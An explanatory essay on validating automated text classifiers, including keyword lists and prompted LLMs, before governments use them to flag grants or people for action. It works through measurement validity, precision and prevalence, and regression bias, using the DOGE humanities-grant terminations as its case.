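# Validating automated text classifiers before they select targets of government action

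## What these classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A text classifier is any rule or model that assigns a document to a category. Governments hold far more text than their staff can read, including grant files, contracts, benefit claims and social media posts. A classifier reduces the reading by marking documents that an official may want to act on, for example by cancelling a grant, opening an investigation or imposing a penalty. The federal judge McMahon (2026) describes one such case in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In March 2025, an official of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the US president's office, searched descriptions of humanities grants for words such as "tribal" and "equality", and ran other descriptions through ChatGPT. Within weeks, more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, had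 ended.

Political scientists use the same tools on speeches, newspapers and blogs, and have long worried about whether the labels mean what they seem to mean. *Text as Data* (2013), a guide to these methods, warned that they are no substitute for close reading and "require extensive and problem-specific validation". Validation here means checking whether a classifier captures the concept it is supposed to.

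### From a concept to a label

That concept is called the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which applies the measurement theory of the social sciences to computer systems, describes constructs as abstractions that nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer socioeconomic status, for example, from incomes or job titles. "Promotes DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) is also a construct, because readers have to infer from the words of a grant abstract whether the project promotes DEI, and two readers may reach different conclusions.

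A codebook leaves less room for disagreement because it gives written rules, usually with examples, for what does and does not count as an instance of the construct. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) reproduces a codebook for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A goal that names the tutorial and includes reading "all the materials" scores 1, and one that gives the number of articles and where the teacher has posted them scores 2. When people apply a codebook to a sample of documents, their labels form a hand-coded benchmark, which a researcher can compare with the classifier's labels.

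A flag is a classifier's decision that a document belongs to the targeted category. Prevalence is the share of all documents that truly belong to that category.

### One abstract, three classifiers

Consider an invented grant abstract:

> This project measures how the diversity of native grasses on restored prairie affects the carbon stored in the soil. Students from two tribal colleges will join the field crews.

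Suppose the codebook defines a project as promoting DEI only if one of its stated aims is to change which social groups take part in or benefit from some activity. The abstract then falls outside the category, because the project's stated aim is to learn about soil and the students are a staffing detail. A broader definition might include it.

The simplest kind of classifier is a keyword list, which flags any document containing a listed term. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, note that people typically build such lists by trying to think of every word that represents the concept. The list that DOGE used for humanities grants included "diversity", "native" and "tribal". It would flag the prairie project for all three terms, although two of them refer to grass there. Some lists also contain word stems. *US keywords*,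 a website that compiles lists reportedly used by American government bodies, gives the example "enhancing divers", which presumably serves to catch both "diversity" and "diverse". Shorter stems match more text, so "divers" alone would also flag documents about underwater divers. Anyone can see why a keyword list flagged a document, but the list ignores context and misses every project that pursues the targeted aim in other words. For example, the description of a mentoring scheme for women in physics need not contain "diversity", "native" or "tribal".

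A trained model starts from labelled examples. People code some hundreds or thousands of abstracts, and a program finds the weights for words that best reproduce those labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this kind, the program adds up the weights of the words in a document to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

P(document belongs to the category) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

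A trained model might have a baseline score of −2 and weights of +1.5 for "diversity", +1 for "tribal", −1.5 for "grasses", −1 for "soil" and zero for every other word in the abstract. The total score is then −2, which gives a probability of about 12%. The model would flag the prairie project with a cut-off of 10% but not with one of 50%. Someone has to set the cut-off, and the right choice depends on which kind of mistake the user minds more.

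The training examples matter just as much. If the coders had labelled only humanities grants, the model would have learned nothing about "grasses" or "soil", the score would have been +0.5, and the probability would have risen to 62%. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, point out that classification methods normally require the labelled and unlabelled documents to come from the same population. They add that this requirement often isn't met, because researchers label texts from one period and then classify texts from later ones. Language changes in between, sometimes because writers deliberately change their wording to win favour or evade detection. Grant applicants who have seen a keyword list have an obvious reason to do so.

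A prompted large language model (LLM) doesn't need a list or, strictly, any labelled examples. The user writes an instruction, called the prompt, and adds the abstract to it. The model then produces a likely continuation, which is the label if the prompt asks for "yes" or "no". Fang and colleagues suggest thinking of this as logistic regression on a much larger scale. Instead of using a few hand-picked predictors, the model computes thousands of features of the input, weights them, and turns the result into a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Fang and colleagues add that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label.

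The classifier's answer therefore depends heavily on the prompt. DOGE's prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and did not define the term. A "yes" for the prairie abstract would be unsurprising, since a project that brings in students from tribal colleges relates to DEI at least a little. A prompt containing the codebook's rule about stated aims would test a different construct, whether the project promotes DEI, and would make "no" more likely.

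Fang and colleagues asked an LLM to score the specificity of students' goals in ten conversations from 0 to 2, without explaining the scores in the prompt. The model's score exceeded the human experts' in seven of the ten. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.222. The model's written reasons suggested that it was also giving credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities. After the researchers revised the prompt several times, alpha rose to 0.894. Ten conversations are too few to establish how well LLMs code in general, but they are enough to show that an LLM can fluently justify a label that measures the wrong construct. A company may also change a cloud-based model without notice, small changes in phrasing can change the labels, and nobody can find the reason for a label by inspecting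 a model's billions of weights, as they could with a keyword list.

### Counting the errors

Errors from any kind of classifier fit in the same table. Suppose an agency holds 1,000 abstracts, of which 100 promote DEI under its codebook, a prevalence of 10%. A classifier flags 100 abstracts, 70 of them correctly.

| | Truly in the category | Truly outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 30 | 100 |
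| Not flagged | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the category, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Recall is the share of documents in the category that the classifier flags, also 70 of 100. The two are equal here only because the classifier flags as many documents as belong to the category. The false positive rate is the share of documents outside the category that the classifier flags, here 30 of 900, or 3.3%. Accuracy is the share of all documents that the classifier labels correctly, here 940 of 1,000, or 94%.

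An agency could truthfully quote any of these figures, but they leave very different impressions. A false positive rate of 3.3% sounds negligible, yet three in ten flagged grants are on the list by mistake. The two figures differ so much because abstracts outside the category outnumber those inside it nine to one, and the difference grows as the category gets rarer.

Accuracy is the least informative of the four measures when the category is rare. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate on these abstracts. Jerzak and colleagues give a more extreme example from the study of international conflict, where the rule "war never occurs" classifies pairs of countries, year by year, with over 99% accuracy but is useless for studying war. Fang and colleagues note that researchers typically use accuracy only when the categories are of similar size, and recommend reporting precision and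 recall for each category alongside a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

The "true" labels in the table come from people applying a codebook, and people make mistakes, so even a careful benchmark contains some errors. An agency that checks only the documents it flagged can fill in only the top row. It can calculate precision from that row, but it cannot calculate recall or the false positive rate without checking some of the 900 abstracts that the classifier did not flag, which include the 30 it missed.

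### Measuring a population and selecting individuals

Now suppose a political scientist uses the same classifier to estimate what share of grants promote DEI. It flags 100 of 1,000 grants, or 10%, which is exactly the true share because the 30 wrong flags and the 30 misses cancel out. As Jerzak and colleagues observe, an imperfect classifier can still give an accurate total if its individual errors offset one another.

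It is even possible to estimate the total without classifying a single document. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, developed a way of doing this, and a stripped-down version with one word conveys the idea. Say that in a hand-coded sample the word "equity" appears in 60% of the abstracts that promote DEI and in 10% of those that do not. In the full collection it appears in 15%. If *p* is the unknown share of abstracts that promote DEI, then

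0.15 = 0.60*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.10. The real method uses many combinations of words and finds the shares that fit them best. It relies on the assumption that, within each category, the words turn up at about the same rates in the sample as in the full collection. Hopkins and King report approximately unbiased estimates of category shares even where the best available classifier does poorly on individual documents. For a researcher that is a fine result. An agency could do nothing with it, because the calculation yields a percentage and no names.

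A classifier can also work well for its users but give a poor estimate of how common a category is. Email users mind losing an important message more than seeing some junk, so engineers tune spam filters to let doubtful messages through. Jerzak and colleagues point out that this biases estimates of how much spam a person receives. They also imagine a method that puts 60% of documents into the right one of eight categories. A search engine with that success rate might satisfy its users, who can try another search term, but the estimated share of a category could be off by as much as 40 percentage points.

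The research literature has therefore mostly pursued a different goal from an agency's. A researcher usually wants a total or a trend, and can tolerate many individual errors if they balance or if a correction can remove the resulting bias. An agency acts on each flagged document, so the 30 grants that the classifier overlooked do not make up for the harm to the 30 grantees whose projects it wrongly flagged. Even if the agency knows that three flags in ten are wrong, it does not know which three. Evidence that a classifier tracks a trend well is therefore weak support for using it to pick out grants, claimants or authors, which is one reason to take the word "problem-specific" in *Text as Data* seriously.

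### What validation can settle

Validation tests whether a classifier's labels fit the construct, meaning the concept they are supposed to measure. Its methods include having an informed reader inspect the labels (face validity) and comparing them with another accepted measure (convergent validity). All of these methods take the construct as given, so even a classifier that passed every test would leave open whether the construct is a lawful and sensible ground for an agency's action, and whether that action is fair to the person affected.

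The humanities case shows that accurate labels don't make the grounds for a decision lawful. The government defended the terminations as a lawful way to carry out presidential orders and reduce spending. McMahon held that they violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that the DOGE officials who decided on them had no statutory authority to do so. Better labels would not have given the officials that authority or changed the statute, which lists among the agency's purposes support for work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage". The government also argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". A ground can also be lawful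 and still make little sense. For example, an agency looking for waste could flag every grant that mentions travel, with perfect precision, and find very little waste.

Whether a decision is fair to a grantee depends on facts that no label contains, such as whether the grantee kept to the terms, had a chance to reply, or had already given something up for the award. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs in the humanities case, says that her grant required her to take a year's leave from her university job. *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California research grants* (Zinshtey, 2026) reports on a separate lawsuit over more than a thousand research grants at the University of California, in which federal agencies conceded that they had screened projects with keywords related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19. The researchers' lawyers say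 the agencies' signed statements show that the agencies terminated no grant for alleged breach of its terms and applied general criteria without assessing how each award was performing. If so, a scientist could lose a grant after meeting all its conditions, even if a classifier had labeled the project correctly.

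## How political scientists validate a text measure

The construct must be defined before a measure of it can be tested. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe how to get from a broad idea to a score for a single case, and later writers on text measures have built on their scheme. Many of Adcock and Collier's examples rate countries as more or less democratic, but the same steps apply to grants.

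### From a broad idea to a score

The scheme has four levels. The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term such as "democracy". The researcher chooses among those meanings and writes an explicit definition, which Adcock and Collier call the systematized concept. The third level consists of indicators, the procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth consists of the scores. For the prairie grant, the background concept is whatever people mean by promoting DEI. The systematized concept is the codebook's rule about stated aims. The indicator is the keyword list or the prompt, and the score is the "yes" or "no" that the abstract receives.

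On this account, a measurement is valid if the scores make sense as readings of the written definition. Someone who objects that the prairie grant got a "yes" under a rule about stated aims is disputing the measurement, while someone who thinks the rule should also count staffing is disputing the concept, which comparing labels cannot settle. Adcock and Collier want researchers to keep these disputes apart because a measure may pass on one meaning of a term and fail on another. DOGE's prompt went straight from the background concept to the indicator, without a definition against which anyone could judge ChatGPT's answers right or wrong.

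Researchers also work back up the levels, from scores to definitions. Scholars of Latin America noticed that the usual procedures could give high democracy scores to elected governments that had little authority over their own armed forces. Some added to the definition a requirement that an elected government have, to a reasonable degree, the power to rule. Coders who keep finding abstracts like the prairie one might likewise add a line saying that staffing details do not count, and would then have to recode the abstracts they had already finished.

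### Why validation starts again with each problem

In *Text as Data*, Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart gave four principles for automated methods. The first three are that all quantitative models of language are wrong but some are useful, that the methods assist human readers rather than replace them, and that no method is best for every task. The fourth is "validate, validate, validate".

Text models need validation largely because their assumptions are false. Nobody knows exactly how a person turns a thought into a paragraph, and many models oversimplify language, for example by ignoring word order. Researchers can therefore defend such a model only by showing how well it works, which changes from one body of text to the next. Grimmer and Stewart cite research showing that general-purpose lists of negative words work poorly on company earnings reports, where "crude" usually refers to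 oil and "cancer" may be the disease that a company's product treats.

Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) similarly argue in *ValiTex* that researchers should validate a text measure again each time they take it to a new context. Scholars choose a text method because it worked on similar problems or because nothing else can handle so many documents, but neither reason shows that it will work on a new collection. A keyword list that performed well on humanities grants could easily fail on geology grants, where an "inclusion" is a bit of foreign material trapped in a crystal.

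### Reading the labels and the definition

The quickest check is for face validity. An informed reader reads random samples of both flagged and unflagged documents and judges whether their labels seem right. The reader also considers whether the overall pattern is plausible. If the classifier flags 60% of soil science grants, something has probably gone wrong.

A reader can also check which words drive the labels. With a keyword list, the reader can count how many documents each term flagged and read a handful for each. This can reveal a serious fault in an afternoon, such as "native" mostly flagging documents about grasses and fish. With a simple trained model, the reader can look up the words with the largest weights. An LLM has no such list to inspect, and the reasons it writes for its labels are a poor substitute.

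An official might see the prairie abstract labeled "yes" because the project widens participation by bringing in students from tribal colleges, or "no" because it studies soil carbon and the students are incidental. Either would sound sensible. A reader who has already seen a label and a fluent reason is likely to ask only whether the label is defensible, and for a borderline document either label may be. The reader can then approve it without applying the codebook. An LLM can justify a wrong label just as easily as a right one, as one did when Fang and colleagues asked it to score students' goals. Checking face validity therefore catches gross errors but is weak evidence by itself. The check is much stronger if the label and reason are hidden until the reader has reached a decision, though the reader is then doing hand coding.

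Lists of words can be just as ambiguous. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) studies topic models, which are programs that find groups of words that tend to occur together. A researcher then reads each group and names it. In one example, a topic's ten most probable words included "health", "access", "affordable" and "medicaid". A researcher would find it hard to tell from such words whether the topic is healthcare or reproductive rights, yet it would mean something quite different if female legislators talked more about one than if they talked more about the other.

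Ying and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into tests that a topic can fail. They refined an earlier method in which crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, see words from one topic plus an intruder from another. If the workers cannot pick out the intruder, the topic's words probably have no shared meaning. They also added tests of topic labels, in which workers judge which of several labels fits a text. These tests catch muddled topics and labels that fit no better than the alternatives, but they can miss a wrong label that fits better than the other options. Ying and colleagues present them as an addition to checks designed for the particular study.

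Content validity is how well the scoring procedure fits the definition, and a researcher can begin to assess it before scoring any documents. Adcock and Collier ask whether the indicator leaves out a key element of the definition and whether it includes anything that doesn't belong. They cite the sociologist Pamela Paxton, who pointed out that several prominent scholars defined democracy as including universal suffrage but used indicators that considered only whether men could vote. When Paxton built an indicator that included women's suffrage, the findings changed substantially. Judged by the codebook's rule about stated aims, DOGE's keyword list has both faults, since it can miss the physics mentoring scheme and it catches the prairie grasses.

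A procedure that looks right can still produce bad scores, for instance if the prompt repeats the codebook word for word but the model applies it badly. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, cite research in which adding a detailed definition to the prompt sometimes made an LLM perform worse. They conclude that researchers always need a precise definition but need not always put it in the prompt, because its main purpose is to let people check the labels against it.

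### Comparing one measure with another

To check convergent validity, researchers compare the classifier with an accepted measure, usually a hand-coded benchmark. Desai and colleagues describe good practice for building one. The researchers write a codebook, train the coders, and have more than one person code each document. The coders then measure how far they agree and discuss the cases on which they differ to sharpen the definition. Comparing the classifier with the benchmark is not very informative until these steps are done.

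The comparison should allow for luck. In the earlier table of 1,000 abstracts, the classifier and the benchmark agreed on 94%. But each put 90% of the abstracts outside the category, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, asks how much of the remaining distance the classifier covered:

kappa = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

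The classifier that flags nothing, despite its 90% accuracy, has a kappa of zero.

Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide before they start how much agreement the intended use requires. Cancelling a grant plausibly requires more agreement than comparing two groups of grants. They also advise researchers not to use the benchmark documents when drafting the prompt, since otherwise they can keep adjusting the wording until it fits those particular documents. They consider it unrealistic to expect near-perfect agreement from an LLM where human coders agree only moderately.

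Researchers can also validate a scale against human judgment. Lowe and Benoit (2013), in *Validating estimates of latent traits from textual data using human judgment*, examined a popular statistical model that places texts along a line, for example from left to right, without any labelled examples. They compared its results with systematic human judgments of the same texts. This check matters because such a model orders texts by whatever makes them differ, which might be style or subject.

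Convergent checks can catch most kinds of error, including wrong labels on individual documents, but only if the benchmark is sound. Two measures may agree because they share a fault. For example, two keyword lists that both contain "diversity" will both flag the prairie grasses. Adcock and Collier cite an analysis of eight indicators of democracy that went beyond simple correlations to look for shared bias. It found that one rater's indicators gave higher scores to countries that were Catholic or had traditional monarchies. Desai and colleagues also worry that a researcher who checks a new measure only against an old one may carry forward the old one's poor definitions.

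A measure has discriminant validity if it does not confuse the intended concept with a neighbouring one. Political scientists have sometimes treated voter turnout as a sign of democracy. Kenneth Bollen found that turnout correlated only weakly with other indicators of democracy, and argued that it measures political participation, a separate concept. To test a DEI classifier, a researcher could gather abstracts about biological diversity, tribal history or racial differences in disease, leaving out any that meet the codebook's rule. A good classifier would flag almost none of them, while DOGE's list would flag many. One study searched an LLM's training data for the benchmark itself. Desai and colleagues count this as a discriminant check too, because a model that has memorised the answers is not measuring the construct. All these checks test only for confusions that somebody has thought of.

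### Comparing a measure with the world

Tests of predictive validity check whether the labels change with something outside the texts. Quinn, Monroe and colleagues, in *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs* (2010), built a topic model of legislative speech that identified both the topics and the speeches belonging to them. According to Ying and colleagues, this and other early work established a routine in which researchers compared word lists, read the speeches or press releases most strongly associated with each topic, and then checked whether attention to a topic responded to outside events. Talk of defence, for example, should increase when a war begins. Likewise, a DEI classifier should flag more grants after an agency opens a programme to recruit scientists from underrepresented groups.

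Hypothesis validity relies on theory. The researcher checks whether the new measure shows a relationship that scholars already accept. One early study of press releases found that US senators talked more about the subjects of the committees they chaired, as anyone would expect. Adcock and Collier discuss a subtler case, in which the political scientist Zachary Elkins tested the claim, accepted by many scholars, that democracies rarely fight one another. He used two kinds of democracy measure, one that graded countries and one that sorted them into democracies and non-democracies. Although the two kinds correlate strongly, the graded measure strongly supported the claim and the two-way sorting gave it no statistically significant support, which counts in favour of the graded measure.

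This check can catch faults that don't show up in a simple correlation between measures. It is useless without a well-established relationship to test against, and it can become circular. If officials assume that universities promote DEI more than museums do, and accept a classifier because it flags more university grants, they cannot cite those flags as evidence that universities promote DEI more.

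Predictive and hypothesis checks usually concern patterns across many documents, so they have the same limitation as estimated totals: the pattern can be correct even when most of the flags are wrong. If half the grants in a diversity programme and 5% of those in an ordinary programme promote DEI, a classifier with 70% recall and a 20% false positive rate would flag 45% of the grants in the diversity programme and 22.5% in the ordinary one. The difference is large and in the expected direction, but only about 16% of the flags in the ordinary programme (3.5 of every 22.5) would be correct.

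### Putting the checks together

Adcock and Collier insist that none of these checks establishes validity alone. Each supplies one kind of evidence, and the researcher must weigh them together. Psychologists who design tests also came to see content validity and related types of validity as parts of a single argument, after a period when they often treated them as separate and any one as sufficient.

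Birkenmaier and colleagues turned this view into a checklist for text measures, with versions for keyword lists, trained models, prompted LLMs and other methods. The checklist has three parts. Substantive evidence covers the reasoning behind the measure, structural evidence covers the properties of the model and its output, and external evidence covers how the measure compares with independent information such as a hand-coded benchmark. Researchers do much of the work before they measure anything. They should explain how the construct would appear in text, why they chose these documents and this method, and what unit they are labelling. For grants, choosing the unit means deciding whether to classify the abstract or the whole proposal, which could matter a great deal if only the proposal states the project's aims.

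Researchers may skip a recommended step but should say why, because every omission leaves more doubt about the measure. GESIS, the German institute where Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner work, has published a filled-in page of the checklist for external evidence. It records a comparison with hand-annotated texts. Two items marked as context-specific, a comparison with substitute labels and a test of whether the measure predicts real-world phenomena, are listed as "Not provided". Even an incomplete form is useful because readers can see which evidence is missing.

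The 2023 checklist has no version for closed commercial services such as ChatGPT. Birkenmaier and colleagues generally refuse to measure social science constructs with them because the model may change without notice. Many social scientists have since used these services for measurement, but the objection still applies to an agency that would need to reproduce a label months later for an appeal.

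### How often scholars run the checks

Ying and colleagues found much less validation in political science's leading journals than methodologists call for. They examined the 20 articles mentioning topic models that three top journals published between January 2018 and January 2021. Twelve offered only lists of words as evidence of what the topics meant, and one of those put its list in the replication files. Five reported a check designed for the study. Ying and colleagues judged that only one had done the extensive, tailored validation that was normal in the early work. They caution that they could count only what the articles reported, that scholars often read many documents without saying so, and that some of the articles used topic models for exploration, where less validation may be enough.

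Birkenmaier and colleagues summarise an earlier systematic review of validation practices, in which only 9% of the validation steps came with a statement of what kind of evidence they were meant to provide. Scholars ran many different checks but rarely explained why they had chosen them.

Desai and colleagues screened 2,143 papers, published in five journals between 2022 and September 2025, for studies in which researchers had prompted an LLM to produce a number or category for a social concept. Three of the journals were in political science, and the others were *Nature Human Behaviour* and *PNAS*, from which they took psychology papers. They found 27 qualifying papers containing 50 such tasks. The LLM coded data in 47 of the tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three. A separate search of three sociology journals found no qualifying papers. Only seven of the 27 papers, with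 11 of the tasks, came from the political science journals, so the results describe practice in leading social science journals better than practice among political scientists.

| What Desai and colleagues found | Tasks (of 50) | Papers (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept named only by a word or short phrase | 29 | 13 |
| General, dictionary-style definition in the prompt | 7 | 7 |
| Detailed definition in the prompt, saying what counts and what does not | 4 | 3 |
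| Comparison with a benchmark or other accepted measure | 39 | 22 |
| No validation reported | 8 | 6 |

In most of the tasks, though not in most of the papers, the researchers left the model to decide what the concept meant. This holds even though the three rows on definitions account for only 40 of the 50 tasks and the paper's chart shows 38 comparisons. In one prompt, researchers asked the LLM to answer 1 or 0 to whether a post was offensive, but didn't define "offensive". DOGE's question about DEI had the same form. Desai and colleagues point out that human coders can make up for a thin definition with shared training and discussion. When an LLM interprets an undefined word, nobody can trace its interpretation to a school of thought or an identifiable group of people.

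Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one type, usually a comparison with a benchmark. People produced the benchmarks for 30 tasks, but for six of these the papers gave no figure for agreement between coders, and some of the others reported only low or moderate agreement. For 16 tasks, the researchers compared the LLM with another computational method, sometimes in addition to human labels. Eight of those comparisons used an off-the-shelf tool, and in six cases the researchers had mostly not tested whether the tool worked on their task. One benchmark consisted of 50 posts out of 68,000. A category that made up a tenth of the 68,000 would have about five examples in that sample.

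Five of the eight tasks without any reported validation produced measurements for a paper's main study. Some of the eight came from papers that validated their other measurements. In one of these papers, the researchers had an LLM label headlines for four concepts and validated only the one that mattered most to their argument. Desai and colleagues suspect that gaps like this reflect priorities more than a lack of suitable methods.

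Missing documentation makes it harder for anyone else to fill the gaps. The papers gave the prompt for 45 tasks and the model for 48, although often only as a product name such as "ChatGPT", which covers many versions. They explained for only six tasks how the researchers turned the LLM's response into a number or category, and for 21 how they handled refusals and other unusable answers. One team discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the request until the model gave a number. Such choices may bias an average in a study, but in a screening programme they determine what happens to somebody's grant, because an abstract that gets no usable answer still has to go on one list or the other.

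These surveys count reported checks in fairly small groups of papers, and LLM practice is changing quickly. Even so, they show that common practice is not a safe benchmark. An agency could define its target in two words, compare the flags with 50 hand-coded documents, report the percentage of agreement and truthfully say that its methods resembled those in leading journals. It would still fall far short of the standard that Adcock, Collier, Grimmer and Stewart set out.

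## What a hand-coded sample can show about individual flags

Suppose an agency validates its classifier as methodologists recommend. It writes a codebook, has trained coders label a random sample of its grants, and finds that the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. Assume for now that both figures are exact. The agency has 10,000 grants, of which 500 promote DEI under the codebook.

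| | Truly in the category | Truly outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels 9,000 of the 10,000 grants correctly, an accuracy of 90%. But only 450 of the 1,400 grants on the agency's list belong there, a precision of 32%, so about two in three are listed by mistake.

Now give the same classifier 10,000 grants of which 3,000 promote DEI. It correctly flags 2,700 of those and wrongly flags 700 of the other 7,000. Precision rises to 79%, although accuracy is still 90% and nothing about the classifier has changed. If *p* is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

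precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

At a prevalence of 1%, precision would fall to 8%.

Precision therefore depends on the collection as much as on the classifier, which is easy to forget when working from a benchmark. Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the hand-coded documents across categories so that a few common ones don't dominate the evaluation, which is a sensible way to learn how a classifier handles each category. But if half the grants in the benchmark promoted DEI, this classifier's precision would be 90%, nearly three times its precision on the agency's own files. An agency with a balanced benchmark should take only the recall and the false positive rate from it, then use them to calculate precision at the prevalence in its own files.

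In 2002 the National Research Council advised the US government on a similar problem, telling it not to rely on polygraphs to screen employees for spies because the results are too inaccurate for that use (National Academies, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening*, 2002). Much of the evidence for polygraphs came from investigations of specific events such as crimes, where they can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance. Spies are presumably much rarer among employees than liars are among crime suspects, so even a test with the same error rates in both settings would raise mostly false alarms when used for screening.

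### Repairing the total but not the list

The classifier flags 14% of the agency's grants, nearly three times the true share of 5%. A researcher who knows the error rates can fix this. The flagged share consists of correct flags, *rp*, and wrong flags, *f*(1 − *p*). Setting the sum equal to 0.14 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The correction recovers the true share, but the 950 wrong flags stay on the list. The formula uses only the number of flags, so it would give the same answer if the classifier had flagged a different 1,400 grants.

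For a single flagged grant, a hand-coded sample gives only the error rate among similar grants. The agency can define that group more narrowly. For example, coders might record which term triggered each flag and find that only 1 of 40 flags triggered by "native" alone was correct. The agency could then improve its list by dropping every such flag, although it would lose a few correct ones. The remaining grants would again share a single error rate until someone sampled a narrower group or read the grants themselves.

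Hopkins and King's method for estimating category shares uses the same algebra, with words in place of flags. The hand-coded documents need not be a random sample and may contain a different mix of categories from the full collection, but the estimate will be wrong if the way people write within a category changes. Suppose applicants learn that "equity" attracts attention, and its rate among projects that promote DEI drops from 60%, as in the earlier example, to 35%, while its rate among other projects stays at 10%. The word now appears in 12.5% of the full collection, and a researcher still using the old 60% would estimate that 5% of projects promote DEI, when 10% do.

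The correction for flags is just as fragile when the category is rare. If the false positive rate in this collection were 12%, a flagged share of 14% would imply that only 2.6% of the grants promote DEI.

### Small errors that follow a pattern

Besides a total, researchers usually want to compare fields or find out what predicts a label. Random classification errors shrink the measured difference in a simple comparison. With this classifier, two fields that truly differ by ten percentage points would appear to differ by eight. Many researchers therefore believe that misclassification can only make their findings more cautious.

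TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that classifier errors can only make a relationship look weaker. This is true of random errors in the simplest kind of regression. In a model with several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can exaggerate a relationship. Errors that correlate with another variable can bias the result in either direction.

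For example, the 10,000 grants could be split evenly between the life sciences and all other fields, with 250 that promote DEI in each group. If the false positive rate is 12% in the life sciences, where "diversity" often describes species, and 8% elsewhere, the classifier wrongly flags 570 life science grants and 380 others. The total is still 950, so every figure in the table above stays the same. But the classifier flags 15.9% of life science grants and 12.1% of the rest. A researcher who relied on the flags would report a gap of nearly four points in the share of grants that promote DEI, when the true shares are equal. With 5,000 grants in each group, the gap would be much too large to attribute to chance, and collecting more grants would make the false finding look more certain.

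Applying the earlier correction with the overall error rates makes the estimates worse, changing the two shares to 7.4% and 2.6%. The researcher has to measure the error rates separately in each field. When the comparison is between two groups of people, the same pattern also determines which group's members are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues found the problem in Perspective, a widely used classifier that detects toxic comments, made by a subsidiary of Google's parent company. They ran it on 448,000 comments from news sites that people had already labelled by hand. It was 92% accurate, and its errors had a correlation of only 0.12 with whether a comment disclosed racial or ethnic identity. When the researchers used Perspective's labels in a regression to explain toxicity, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but they found no detectable relationship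 when they used the hand labels. In another regression, to explain which comments disclosed identity, Perspective's errors obscured a direct relationship between disclosure and likes.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami and colleagues, 2023) shows that putting labels straight into an analysis can produce substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals even when the labels are 80% to 90% accurate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about labels that are 95% accurate. It relies on a formal result from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) that if the errors are related to the variables under study, the estimates stay biased however small the average error is.

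### Corrections that use the hand-coded documents

One remedy is to model the classifier's mistakes. TeBlunthuis and colleagues use the hand-coded documents to estimate how likely the classifier is to assign each label, given the true category and other variables such as the field. For a document that nobody has coded, they weight both possibilities, that it belongs to the category and that it doesn't, by their probabilities. They compared this method with three others in simulations of four situations, using classifiers that were only 72% to 74% accurate and 100 to 400 hand-coded documents. In one situation, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Only their method converged on the right answer in all four as the amount of data grew.

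The method works only if the model of the classifier's mistakes is right. A researcher who left field out of that model would still find the false gap between the life sciences and other fields. The method also treats the human labels as correct.

Egami and colleagues developed a method that needs no model of the mistakes, called design-based supervised learning. The researcher picks documents for hand coding at random, so that every document has a known chance of selection above zero, for example 100 in 10,000. In its simplest form, the method then gives each document a corrected value. Write 1 for a document in the category and 0 for one outside it. A document that nobody coded keeps the classifier's label. For a hand-coded document,

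corrected value = classifier's label + (human label − classifier's label) / chance of selection

A wrong flag that the coders catch therefore gets a corrected value of 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01, or −99, and a miss they catch gets 0 + (1 − 0)/0.01, or +100. Suppose the 100 hand-coded grants include ten wrong flags and one miss. The corrected values for all 10,000 grants add up to 1,400 − 1,000 + 100 = 500, which is the true number. For a regression, the researcher uses the corrected values in place of the labels.

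A value of −99 makes no sense as a description of one grant. It offsets similar errors among the grants that nobody read, and the other 940 wrongly flagged grants still have the value 1. Egami and colleagues designed the method for researchers who label documents and then use regressions to explain the labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to cases where the coders make mistakes. They also aim to measure how a concept varies across groups, rather than to check whether each text has the right label.

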